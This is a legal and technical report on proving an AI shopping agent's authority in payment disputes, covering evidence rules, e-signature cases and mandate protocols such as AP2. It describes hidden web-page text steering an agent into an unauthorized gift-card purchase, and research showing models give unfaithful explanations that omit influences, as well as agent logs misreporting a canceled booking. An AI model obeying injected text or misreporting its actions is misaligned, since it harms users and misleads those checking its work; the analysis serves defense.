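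The UK government has committed to start revoking the detailed rules on strong customer authentication so that the FCA can replace them with rules that focus more on results. The law firm Pinsent Masons, quoted in Glenbrook's *What New Rules for Agentic AI in Payments Might Look Like*, thinks the current requirements are badly suited to agents that make many payments for one consumer. The firm expects new rules on consent and a clear allocation of liability for an agent's errors as well as for fraud.

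In the same consultation, the Treasury proposes a new right that isn't specifically about agents but could affect them. It would let payment initiation services lodge a mandate with a customer's bank for a series of payments, which may vary in amount. A licensed agent provider might use such a mandate to pay without asking Dana each time. If the mandate included her limit, her bank would have its own record of what she allowed and could refuse payments above that limit. The Treasury hasn't decided the right's scope, including whether a mandate could cover a payee the agent has yet to choose.

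A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK payments* (2026) says the consultation closed on 6 October and expects the core consumer protections to remain in legislation. Buckingham Capital Consulting's *UK payment services regulation 2026* (2026) says nothing had yet changed for payment firms that month.

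## How authorization is proved in court

A lawsuit over an AI agent's purchase will usually depend on computer records, such as the user's instruction, the agent provider's logs and the merchant's order page. A party that relies on a record must first persuade the judge to admit it as evidence. Admitting a record doesn't settle how much it proves, which lawyers call its weight, so a jury can still disbelieve a log that the judge admitted.

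US federal courts apply the Federal Rules of Evidence, and most states have similar rules. These rules don't bind a bank investigating a complaint, and arbitrators and small claims judges can usually consider almost any evidence. So in most disputes over a $740 ticket, how convincing the evidence is will matter far more than whether it is admissible.

### Getting a record admitted

A record must be relevant, which means only that it makes some fact that matters to the case more or less likely. Dana's instruction to spend under $500 easily meets that standard.

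The party must also show that the record is genuine. Evidence lawyers call this authentication too, but they mean authenticating a document, not a person's identity. Under Rule 901, the party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the record is what the party claims it is. Testimony from a witness who knows the record is usually enough.

A party can also authenticate machine-produced records under Rule 901(b)(9) by describing the process or system that produced them and showing that it gives an accurate result. For an agent's log, the provider's engineer might explain how the software writes an entry whenever the agent opens a page or sends a payment, and how the company checks those entries against what happened.

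Parties seldom rely on Rule 901(b)(9) to authenticate evidence. The essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* found only nineteen federal opinions discussing the rule between January 2020 and 1 April 2026, and in only two had the party offering the evidence relied on it. Thirteen of the opinions also mentioned testimony from a witness with knowledge. Some judges demanded more than the low standard for authentication suggests. One judge in New York refused to admit a whole set of spreadsheets of encrypted messages because the government's certificate did nothing to establish where the information came from or whether it was reliable. A judge could refuse to admit an agent provider's printout for the same reason if it comes with only a covering letter.

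A proper certificate can replace a live witness. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person certifies that an electronic process produced the record and that the process is accurate. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. The person certifying the copy usually compares hash values, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. If anyone changes the file, its hash changes. Matching hashes show that the copy is faithful, but not whether someone altered the original before it was copied. Both rules require that the other side get notice and a chance to inspect the record.

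The last obstacle is hearsay, a statement made outside court that a party offers as evidence that its contents are true. Judges generally exclude hearsay because the other side can't cross-examine whoever made the statement. Only a person can make a hearsay statement, so the rule generally doesn't cover entries that software creates automatically, such as the time of a payment. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output either, since nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

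Logs also contain people's words, and their status under the hearsay rule depends on who offers them. If the airline uses Dana's instruction against her, the rule exempts it as an opposing party's statement. If Dana offers it, she can argue that "book a flight under $500" is a command, not an assertion, and that it matters because she gave it. An email she wrote a week later, insisting that she had set a limit, is weaker because she would be using it to prove what she had said earlier, which is hearsay.

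Rule 803(6) makes an exception to the hearsay rule for records that a business makes as a regular practice, at or near the time of an event, using information from someone with knowledge. The exception doesn't apply if the other side shows that the record is untrustworthy. A bank employee's routine note that Dana phoned on Tuesday should qualify. A report that the agent provider writes after Dana threatens to sue may not, because courts are wary of documents prepared for litigation.

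### Proposed rules for AI evidence

The Committee has spent three years considering whether these rules are adequate for AI. One concern is that a party could avoid the tests for expert testimony by offering an AI system's conclusions without an expert. For example, a technician might type in a question and print the answer without knowing whether the system is reliable.

In August 2025 the Committee published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, according to the law firm Baker Botts, and many critics thought its term "machine-generated evidence" too broad. In May 2026 the Committee rewrote the proposal instead of advancing it. Under the new draft, if AI output would count as expert testimony if a human gave it, the party offering it must show that it rests on sufficient data and reliable methods. That ordinarily requires an expert who can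 explain the system.

The new version would need another round of public comment and could not take effect before December 2029, if at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

Even if the judiciary adopted the draft, it would not cover most of an agent's records. A shopping agent fits the draft's definition of AI, which includes systems whose decisions influence "virtual environments," but a log entry showing that the agent paid $740 at 2:14 p.m. is not an expert opinion. The draft would arguably apply if the provider had another model read the log and conclude that the purchase was within Dana's instructions.

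The Committee is also considering a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes, which it discussed in Boston on 15 October. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that a party who claims generative AI fabricated an item would first have to produce evidence of fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than today's. This could matter to Dana if her only proof of the $500 limit is an easily faked screenshot of her chat. She would do better to export the conversation from her account, because the Committee's reporter has suggested treating the absence of the original file as one sign of fabrication.

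### Disputed electronic signatures

The closest decided cases involve people who deny signing an arbitration agreement electronically, and several of the leading ones come from California's appeals courts. Under California's version of UETA, anyone relying on an electronic signature must prove that it was the act of the alleged signer. The judge who decides whether to send a case to arbitration also decides whether the person signed, so these rulings show both what evidence judges admit and what evidence persuades them.

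In *Ruiz v. Moss Bros. Auto Group* (2014), a car dealership produced an agreement with Ernesto Ruiz's printed name, the words "Electronic Signature," and a date and time. Ruiz didn't remember signing it. The dealership's business manager declared that Ruiz had signed it, and that each employee used a unique login and password to review such forms. But she never explained how she knew the signature was his, or stated that only someone using his login could have put it there. The court said that the burden of authenticating an electronic signature is not great, but it found that the dealership had not met it and refused to enforce the agreement.

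In *Espejo v. Southern California Permanente Medical Group* (2016), the employer's systems consultant described how the company sent a doctor his private user name and password, and the steps he had to take before his name could appear on the signature page. She concluded that only someone with those credentials could have signed. The court held that these details were enough to show that the signature was the doctor's act.

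Using a well-known signing service does not make up for failing to explain how a contract was signed. In *Fabian v. Renovate America* (2019), Rosa Fabian denied signing a contract to finance solar panels. The lender pointed to DocuSign markings on the contract, including a note that identity verification was complete. It lost because it didn't explain who had sent her the contract, how she had received and signed it, or what DocuSign had done to verify her identity.

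In *Bannister v. Marinidence Opco* (2021), the employer's description of its signing process helped the employee's case. Maureen Bannister said she had never seen the arbitration agreement. The employer could not show that she had a private user name and password, and its human resources staff had the information needed to complete the forms in her name. The trial judge found that the employer had not proved she signed, and the appeals court upheld that finding.

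Companies tend to win when they can show that the credentials were unique and private, and when a witness who knows the system explains each step between the login and the signature. A timestamp or a vendor's certificate is weak evidence without that explanation.

AI agents disrupt the first part of this pattern. The reasoning in *Espejo* links an action to a person through a password, assuming that only that person has it. If Dana's agent can log in as her and press "approve," it is in much the same position as the human resources staff in *Bannister*. To prove that Dana gave the approval, the provider should show that approving required something the agent didn't have, such as her fingerprint on her own phone.

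The cases also help only with proving who gave an instruction. Each employer or lender had a fixed document, and the dispute was about who signed it. In variant B, the $740 ticket, Dana admits giving the instruction, so the cases don't help there.

### Ranking what the agent leaves behind

An agent produces several kinds of record, and a long log can look more persuasive than it is. In a dispute over whether Dana permitted a particular purchase, their approximate order of strength is as follows:

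1. Her approval of that purchase, saved with the screen she saw. This is the best evidence because it covers the actual terms. If the provider saved only the click, it has to prove separately what the screen displayed.
2. Her instruction, or prompt, in her exact words. This is the best evidence of a standing delegation. It proves any limit she stated, but it may leave other conditions open.
3. Her permission settings at the time of the purchase. A $500 cap that she typed in is nearly as good as an instruction. A default that she never opened says little about her wishes, and a screenshot of today's settings doesn't show last month's.
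4. What she did afterwards. Taking the flight can ratify the purchase, which may make her earlier permission irrelevant. A complaint within the hour supports her account but doesn't prove it, since people also regret purchases quickly.
5. The agent's messages to her. A confirmation email shows that she had a chance to object. It counts for much more if the provider can prove that she read it.
6. Tool-call logs, which record each action the agent took through other software, such as a search or a payment. They seldom show what she allowed.
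7. The model's own explanation of why it bought the ticket.

The second item is only as useful as its wording is clear. Proskauer imagines a user who asks for "two boxes of 101 Dalmatians Premium dog food" and receives 101 two-packs. Anyone who reads the prompt can see the mistake. In another example, a user asks for a hotel room in New York City for a conference, and the agent books a cheap one in Queens, far from the event. The saved prompt proves that the user asked for New York City and mentioned a conference, but not how close she wanted to be. Her calendar might help, if the agent had access to it.

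Goodwin advises providers that a voice prompt or a checkbox is not enough, and that the record should establish what the consumer reviewed and authorized, when, and under what conditions. Many logging systems are not built to record this. TinyFish's *Who Pays to Unwind It* describes work by researchers at Splunk and Cisco, who traced the problem to log formats rather than the amount companies log. Current formats have no place for the scope of what the user delegated.

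Which evidence matters most depends on the dispute. In variant A, where a thief uses Dana's stolen password, her account may contain a perfect prompt and approval that she never gave. The login history then matters most, along with any check the thief could not have passed. In variant C, where hidden text on a web page made the agent buy a gift card, the tool-call log matters most if it includes the contents of the pages the agent opened. If it lists only their addresses, the stranger who hid the text may have removed it before anyone looks.

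### The model's own explanation

Research gives good reasons not to rely on an agent's explanation of why it made a bad purchase, even if the explanation is fluent and detailed.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong. They justified those answers with plausible reasoning that almost never mentioned the pattern.

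Newer models that write out their reasoning before answering have a similar problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) slipped hints about the answer into the questions. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 acknowledged them 39% of the time.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) compares Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 with the computation it performed. One internal path estimated the total, and another computed the last digit. When the model was asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

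All these models are old now, and explanations from current ones may be more accurate, but a party that wants a court to rely on such an explanation should have to show that they are.

A model's failure to mention an influence is especially weak evidence that the influence was absent. In variant C, the agent might explain that it bought the gift card because it seemed like good value. The hidden text could still have affected the purchase, just as the models in the hint experiments often used a hint without mentioning it. Explicit mentions are somewhat more useful. If reasoning that the provider saved before the purchase includes the sentence "the limit is $500, but this is the only flight left," Dana can at least show that the limit had reached the model.

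Explanations the agent writes after the purchase are even weaker evidence. The model produces them from whatever text it has, including the user's question. If Dana asks, "Why did you ignore my limit?" the agent may well apologize for ignoring it, whether or not she ever set one. Her screenshot of the apology is therefore poor evidence against the provider, and a confident denial would not help the provider any more.

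An expert could also test whether the hidden text caused the purchase by running the same model many times on the saved web page, with and without the text, and counting how often it buys the gift card. If it buys the card in 80 of 100 runs with the text and in none without it, the text very probably caused the purchase. This test works only if the provider has kept the page and the same version of the model.

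### The Post Office's Horizon system

Ordinary software logs deserve more trust than a model's explanation, but courts can trust them too much. From 1999, British Post Office branches used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmaster who ran the branch and often prosecuted. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data.

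The law made these cases harder to defend. Until 1999, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer worked unless there was evidence that it hadn't. A sub-postmaster who suspected an error needed evidence from inside the system, which the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled.

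Lee Castleton's case shows how this worked in a civil court. The Post Office sued him over a shortfall of about £25,000. He represented himself in the High Court and blamed Horizon for the shortfall. In 2007 the judge held that, because Castleton had signed the branch's accounts, he had to show that they were wrong. He couldn't, and he also had to pay the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000.

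In 2019, in a case brought by more than 500 claimants, Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls and had done so. Fujitsu had kept records of known errors, and its staff could change a branch's data remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024. In 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption and on how criminal courts should treat evidence from software more generally.

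Dana would face a similar imbalance. The provider designed the agent, runs it, writes the log and knows about past malfunctions. If a court presumed that the log was right, she would have to disprove it with evidence that only the provider has. The American rules are better in this respect, because the party offering a record must provide some evidence that it is genuine. But that is a low standard, and a plausible description of the system could meet it even if the system had a serious bug.

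Her lawyer should therefore ask for bug reports and incident records from the same period, and a list of everyone who can edit the log. It also helps to compare the log with records the provider doesn't control, such as the airline's order and the bank's payment data. Two reports from the provider's database are not independent, because a single error could affect both.

The reliability of a log entry also depends on which part of the system wrote it. In a well-designed agent, ordinary software records each payment as it happens. A log that instead contains the model's summary of what it did has some of the weaknesses of the model's explanations. For example, the summary can list a booking as canceled when the airline's site rejected the request.

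### Lost and deleted logs

If a log has been lost, a US federal court may apply Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The rule covers electronic information that a party should have preserved for a lawsuit but lost by failing to take reasonable steps, and that cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to cure that harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss. The judge can impose the severest sanctions, including telling the jury to presume that the log was unfavorable, only after finding that the party meant to deprive the other side of it.

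A party's duty to preserve evidence begins only when it should reasonably expect a lawsuit. If a provider deletes every log after 30 days, and Dana's is deleted before she complains, the provider has probably done nothing wrong under the rule. She should write to the provider as soon as she sees the charge, identify the purchase and ask it to keep the prompt, settings and log. The provider would then find it much harder to excuse deleting them.

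Rule 37(e) is less help when Dana is suing her bank, because the provider isn't a party to that case. Either side can subpoena the provider's records, but not ones the provider has already deleted. If the records are gone, the burden of proof decides the case.

Many legal deadlines are much longer than 30 days. A consumer has a year to sue under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, and a European customer has up to 13 months to report an unauthorized payment. Regulation E requires banks to keep evidence of their own compliance for at least two years, but that evidence doesn't include what a customer told her agent.

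Keeping every record also puts users' privacy at risk, since people tell AI systems private things. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments to users. The obligation to keep new data ended that September. A provider could avoid most of the privacy problem by keeping a small file for each purchase, with the relevant instruction, the limits in force, any approval screen and the payment steps, and deleting the rest of the conversation on its usual schedule.

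### Regulators on audit trails

No American regulator has prescribed such a file for consumers' shopping agents. The nearest thing to official guidance is a remark by Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* quotes him as saying that "audit trails tell the real story." Both that article and PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) report his wider point that companies can't avoid responsibility by blaming their software.

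Zweifel-Keegan thinks the remark creates a de facto federal standard. In his view, companies may not survive scrutiny under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices, unless they keep tamper-proof logs showing who authorized each task, what permissions the agent had and what limits the company enforced. Such logs are worth keeping, but he overstates the law. A chairman's comment at an event is not a rule, and Ferguson also said this was not the time for new laws. Poor logs alone do not violate Section 5, though a provider that has them might violate it if it had promised users a complete record or a firm spending limit.

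The European Union's AI Act is more specific, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Once the rules for these systems apply, the companies that provide and use them must keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. An agent that books flights is probably not high-risk, so the duty wouldn't cover Dana's purchase. Even for high-risk systems, the logs are mainly meant for tracing risks and monitoring how the system operates, and they can do both without including the user's exact instruction.

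## Signed mandates and what they leave out

An agent provider's log is awkward evidence because the provider writes it, stores it and can edit it. Signed mandates are meant to give the shop and the payment companies a record of the user's permission that they can check themselves, both before the purchase and in a later dispute. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes a similar approach, which would extend the login systems that websites already use so that an agent could show who had delegated a task to it. Google announced its own design for payments, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for passkeys and other passwordless logins.

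### How a digital signature works

A digital signature uses two mathematically related numbers called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret, often inside a phone's security chip, and makes the public key available to anyone. To sign a document, her device computes the document's hash and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the document. If someone changes "$500" to "$5,000" after she signs, the check fails, and nobody without the private key should be able to produce a new signature that passes.

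A valid signature shows that someone, or some software, used a particular private key, and that the data hasn't changed since. It doesn't show whose key it was, so a party the merchant trusts has to vouch that the key belongs to Dana.

### Buying with the user present

Suppose Dana is at her phone when her agent finds a flight. The agent fills a cart, and the airline signs a checkout that states what it will sell her and at what price. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the agent then drafts two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what she is buying, and the Payment Mandate covers the amount, payee and card. (Older descriptions of AP2 use the names Cart Mandate and Intent Mandate.) Both drafts contain the hash of the airline's signed checkout, so nobody can attach her approval of one order to another.

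The agent sends the drafts to a "trusted surface," a screen designed to get the user's informed consent. No language model may run it, since a model could misstate what Dana is approving. She reads the details and confirms with a check such as a fingerprint, and the trusted surface then signs both mandates.

The Payment Mandate goes to the credential provider, the company that supplies the means of payment, such as a digital wallet. If the mandate passes the provider's checks, the provider issues a payment token. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the airline, which compares that mandate with the order it signed. The airline's payment processor checks that the token belongs to that order.

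To complete the record, the airline signs a receipt for the order and the processor signs one for the payment. Each receipt contains the hash of the corresponding mandate. A company that rejects a mandate must also return a signed receipt that states the reason.

But Dana's mandate may be signed with the agent provider's key instead of her own. AP2's *Agent Authorization* allows two arrangements. In the first, an issuer that merchants trust gives her a credential, and the trusted surface signs with the key tied to it. In the second, the agent provider signs with its own key to confirm that she consented. The second is simpler to set up, but each merchant has to decide whether to trust each provider. It also produces weaker evidence in a dispute between Dana and the provider, because the mandate is only the provider's own statement that she agreed, in a form that is hard to alter later.

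### Buying while the user is away

AP2 handles a standing delegation differently. Its documentation gives the example of a user who wants to buy two concert tickets near the stage, for no more than $1,000, as soon as they go on sale. The agent must first tell her how it has interpreted the request. She then uses the trusted surface to approve a set of conditions, and the surface signs them as "open" mandates. The mandates contain the agent's public key so that no other agent can use them. AP2 recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows.

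Once the agent finds a match, it fills in "closed" mandates for that purchase and signs them with its own key. It presents them together with the open ones, so the companies can trace the purchase back to the user's conditions even though she never signs the purchase itself.

Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant compares the order with the conditions in the open Checkout Mandate, and the credential provider compares the payment with those in the open Payment Mandate. Both must use conventional software for this, not a language model. If the software doesn't recognize a condition, it must treat that condition as failed. The merchant can then ask the user to come back and approve the purchase herself.

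An agent might try to use one open mandate twice, such as by booking with two airlines at once. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting the mandate again until it receives a signed rejection receipt. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* adds that the agent's model must be unable to tamper with these receipts, and that payment companies may reject overlapping mandates.

### Who has the records in a dispute

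In a dispute, the agent provider should be able to produce both mandates and both receipts. The airline should have the Checkout Mandate and its receipt. The credential provider, the payment processor and possibly the card network should have the Payment Mandate and its receipt. This is an improvement on a single company's log because if the agent provider altered its copy of the order, the hash would no longer match the airline's.

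Neither Dana nor the bank that issued her card is on the list of parties who may be able to produce these records. To find out what she agreed to buy, the bank may have to ask the airline or the provider. The AP2 specification acknowledges that an automated way to retrieve the Checkout Mandate would be useful, but the current version doesn't include one. It also doesn't set how long anyone must keep the records, so a provider could comply with AP2 and still delete its copies before Dana sees her statement.

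### A mandate for Dana's flight

The open mandates below express Dana's instruction, a return flight for under $500, about as well as AP2's standard fields allow. The payment fields come from AP2's *Payment Mandate*, and the values are invented.

| Mandate | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Allowed merchants | Three named airlines |
| Checkout | Line items | One ticket from a list of acceptable fares |
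| Payment | Amount range | At most 49,999 cents, in US dollars |
| Payment | Allowed payees | The same three airlines |
| Payment | Allowed payment instrument | Her card ending in 1881 |
| Payment | Reference | The hash of the open Checkout Mandate |
| Both | Agent's public key | The key her agent will sign with |
| Both | Expiry | Midnight on Friday |

The line-items field works well for shopping from a catalog but is awkward for booking a flight. It lists acceptable products by identification number and title. In AP2's example, the buyer will take a shoe in either red or blue, plus one particular pair of socks. For a flight, the agent would have to search first and list every acceptable fare, and it could not buy a cheaper one that appeared the next day. Dana could leave the field out, but her mandates would then let the agent buy anything the three airlines sell for under $500.

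#### Variant B, the $740 ticket

The mandates should stop this purchase. The closed Payment Mandate would list 74,000 cents, above the maximum of 49,999, so the credential provider would have to refuse the token and return an error. If the payment went through anyway, Dana would have her signed limit as evidence, and the records would help show which company failed to enforce it.

The airline's position would change too. AP2 has no standard price limit for the Checkout Mandate, so the airline itself still might not see Dana's $500 limit. But its payment processor receives the Payment Mandates along with the token, so Dana could argue that the airline had reason to know of her limit through the processor. That argument would help her under both agency law and the law of mistake.

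All of this assumes that everyone reads the number the same way. AP2 defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but an example just below the definition gives it as 100.50. If one company's software wrote 49,999 to mean cents and another's read it as dollars, the limit would be 100 times too high and the signature would still be valid.

#### Variant C, the gift card

The $400 price is within the limit, but the seller of the gift card isn't one of the three airlines, so the credential provider should refuse to pay. If one of the airlines sold the card, only the line-items field would rule out the purchase.

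The gift card seller may not use AP2. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a related standard for how agents and shops exchange orders, applies the mandate rules only when both the shop and the agent's platform support them. If the agent also has access to Dana's ordinary card number, it can spend her money at any shop that doesn't ask for a mandate.

#### Variant D, the impossible connection

The $480 ticket is within the price limit, and the airline is on the list. The fare may be on the list too, if the agent didn't notice the problem when it compiled the list. If so, the ticket passes every test. The airline would have signed evidence that Dana allowed the purchase, but she would still argue that no one asks for a flight they can't take.

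AP2 lets developers define new conditions, so someone could add a minimum connection time. Dana or her agent would have to think of it in advance, and the airline's software would have to recognize it. If the software didn't recognize the condition, it would treat it as failed, and Dana would have to approve the ticket herself, which would at least give her a chance to see the flight times.

### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

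Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent in March 2026, after developing it with Google. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, explains that AP2 standardizes how companies define and communicate a user's consent, while Verifiable Intent standardizes the evidence of that consent. Mastercard has also contributed Verifiable Intent to the Alliance, whose working groups are now responsible for turning it and AP2 into common standards.

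The main addition is a stronger link between the key and the cardholder. In the draft described in Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a delegated purchase has three layers of signatures:

1. The credential provider signs a credential that connects the cardholder's identity and the last four digits of her card to a key on her device. It lasts about a year.
2. She uses that key to sign her conditions and name the agent's key. These last between 24 hours and 30 days.
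3. The agent signs the final payment for the card network and the final checkout for the merchant. These last about five minutes.

If the user approves the final purchase herself, the third layer isn't needed. Either way, the chain begins with a company that knows the cardholder, so the evidence doesn't depend only on the agent provider's claims.

In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026) promises that the record will capture "the consumer's specific instructions" and that everyone will be able to rely on it in a dispute. But under the draft, software can enforce conditions such as the amount, the payee and the merchant, while descriptions such as brand, color and size are only for information. If Dana's mandate described the purchase as a "return flight with a workable connection," that description could be useful in court but would not stop the agent from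 buying the wrong ticket.

### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Visa's protocol instead helps a shop tell whether a visitor to its website is a legitimate agent or a malicious bot. Visa launched it with the internet company Cloudflare in October 2025 (Visa, 2025). An approved agent signs its requests to the shop's website, and the shop checks the signature with the agent's public key, as Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that shops check these signatures against Visa's registry of approved agents.

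The agent can also pass on payment details and whether the customer already has an account with the shop. Another field, "Agent Intent," contains the agent's plan to look up or buy a product but does not include Dana's $500 limit.

The signature could still matter in a lawsuit, because the airline would know it was dealing with an agent. The usual test for apparent authority would then fit better. Visa's approval alone still wouldn't satisfy that test, because the approval isn't something Dana did.

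### EMVCo's draft framework

A signed document records what a user permitted on one day, but is less suited to tracking how much of that permission remains. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. A $70 purchase is within the limit, and the next two may be as well, but the fourth could exceed it even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. AP2 has a budget field for this, but whoever checks it has to know about all the earlier purchases.

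To address this problem, EMVCo, the card networks' joint technical body, proposed shared "Intent Services" in a draft framework in September 2026 (EMVCo, 2026). The companies involved in a payment could use these services to register a consumer's permission, look it up and keep it up to date before, during and after a purchase. Clinton Allen, who chairs EMVCo's task force on agent payments, says the services would complement the cryptographic proof that systems like Verifiable Intent provide. EMVCo may also develop a standard signal to show that a payment involved an agent.

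Such a service would keep a copy of Dana's permission outside the agent provider's systems, but it would also give another company a detailed record of what she plans to buy. The framework is only a consultation draft, and its comment period ended on 30 September. Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* points out that EMVCo isn't creating a new rule for subscriptions.

### Is the proof "non-repudiable"?

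AP2's designers promise "a non-repudiable, cryptographic audit trail for every transaction." In cryptography, non-repudiation means that the holder of a private key can't credibly deny that the key produced a signature. Authorization is a broader question, and a person can deny having authorized a purchase on several grounds without questioning the cryptography.

Dana can deny that she was holding the device. In variant A, a thief has the password to her account with the agent provider. He should fail if signing a mandate requires a fresh fingerprint on her phone, but he gets a valid mandate if the provider signs for anyone who has logged in. Even a check on her phone may accept a passcode that her family knows. As in the California cases on electronic signatures, the party relying on the mandate would have to explain what prevented anyone else from using the key.

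She can also say that the conditions she signed weren't the ones she asked for. The agent drafts the mandates, so it could turn "under $500" into a limit of $5,000, and she might approve the draft without reading it closely. Her signature would then be strong evidence that she approved a limit she never asked for. AP2's mandates have no standard field for her original words, and its designers list the content of users' prompts among the information they want to protect. In Fortune, Aashis Luitel proposes that the provider keep the original request, convert it into limits that other companies can enforce, and show those limits to the user for approval before the agent starts. A court could then compare the two versions to see whether the conversion went wrong.

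The parties may also dispute what was on the screen. AP2's designers say that verified mandates can serve as evidence of what the user saw, but a mandate contains data, not a picture of the screen. In one of their examples, in which a user buys a $150 rabbit, the agent sends her wallet a request with the text for the confirmation screen in one part and the mandates for her to sign in another. A court would need some assurance that the text matched the mandates, for instance from a wallet that compares them or keeps both.

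Finally, the agent may have been misled. In variant C, the agent's signature on the gift card order would be genuine, because the hidden text changed the agent's decision, not the data it signed. If the agent read that text before drafting the open mandates, the conditions Dana approves could even include terms the stranger wanted.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* identifies spoofed mandates and coerced agents among the protocol's weaknesses and recommends protecting keys in hardware.

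AP2's designers have a reasonable answer to part of this. They treat the agent as a potential attacker, so they keep language models away from the trusted surface and the checks. The provider must also prevent the agent from using the provider's signing key without going through the trusted surface. A misled agent can then do only what the signed conditions allow, provided it has no other way to pay. PayPal, which supports AP2, adds that accountability rests with real entities such as the user, the merchant or the card issuer, not with the agent.

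Elsewhere, AP2's documentation describes the protocol's aim more modestly, as providing "supporting evidence" that helps payment networks work out who is liable. That description is better than "non-repudiable" because mandates are probably more useful for blocking a $740 payment than for settling what Dana meant by "a return flight."

### Legal effect

A mandate can count as evidence without a special law. UETA already allows a party to prove in any manner whose act an electronic record was, and a mandate backed by testimony about how the system protected the key could be persuasive. It isn't clear that any court, regulator or card network has treated a valid mandate as conclusive. AP2 and Verifiable Intent don't claim that effect, and both leave dispute resolution to others. Mastercard's draft also states that it makes no compliance claims and is not legal advice.

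Businesses could give mandates more force by contract. A firm and its bank could agree to check signed mandates as their security procedure under Article 4A. If the bank met the article's requirements, a payment order that passed the check would usually bind the firm even if nobody had authorized it. An American bank couldn't bind a consumer this way, because consumers can't waive their protection against unauthorized payments.

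In the EU, a bank and its customer could agree that she consents to a payment by signing a mandate. A mandate for a finished purchase would fit the rule on dynamic linking fairly well, but an open one would not.

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, in Congress on 21 July 2026. According to Luitel, it would generally require certain agents that act for users to keep real-time records of what they do. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority to an agent.

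Luitel thinks the bill leaves a gap. In his example, a user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one using access she approved weeks earlier. The provider has her instruction, the retailer has the order and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but the bill would not expressly require anything that links them.

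## Standing delegations compared with specific approvals

AP2's open mandates are standing delegations because they let an agent buy something the user hasn't seen yet. People gave each other permission in advance long before software existed. The rules for such permission show what legislators and regulators thought a person needed before someone else could spend her money without asking each time.

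### General agents and powers of attorney

Older agency law distinguishes a general agent, who handles a continuing series of transactions, from a special agent, who has authority for one transaction or a few unconnected ones. A company's purchasing manager is a general agent, while a friend a collector sends to bid on one painting is a special agent.

Under the second Restatement of Agency (1958), a general agent could bind the principal by doing things that usually go with the job, even if the principal had forbidden them, as long as the other party reasonably believed the agent was allowed to do them. The third Restatement mostly reaches the same results through apparent authority. An AI agent that books one flight for Dana resembles a special agent, while one that does all her household shopping resembles a general agent. As Dana delegates more, a seller who knows about the agent can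 reasonably assume it has more authority, so limits she hasn't told the seller about protect her less.

A power of attorney is a document that gives someone authority to act for the person who signs it, often for years. More than half of the US states have adopted the Uniform Power of Attorney Act (2006). Under that Act, a document that grants authority to do everything the signer could do is enough for ordinary business, but it doesn't cover some acts that are easy to abuse or hard to reverse unless it grants them expressly. These include making gifts, changing the beneficiary of a life insurance policy, creating a trust, and passing the authority on to someone else.

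Software can't hold a power of attorney because it isn't a person, but an agent provider could copy the idea. "Do my shopping" might cover groceries, but gift cards, subscriptions and handing the task to another company's agent would each need express permission. In variant C, where hidden text on a web page makes Dana's agent buy a $400 gift card, this rule would give her a clear argument that the agent had no authority to buy it.

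### Recurring debits from a bank account

Regulation E has special rules for preauthorized transfers, which a consumer authorizes in advance to recur at substantially regular intervals, such as a monthly gym fee. The consumer must sign or "similarly authenticate" a written authorization, and whoever obtains it must give her a copy. An electronic authorization qualifies if it provides a way to identify her, such as a security code, and shows that she agreed. The terms must also be clear and easy to understand.

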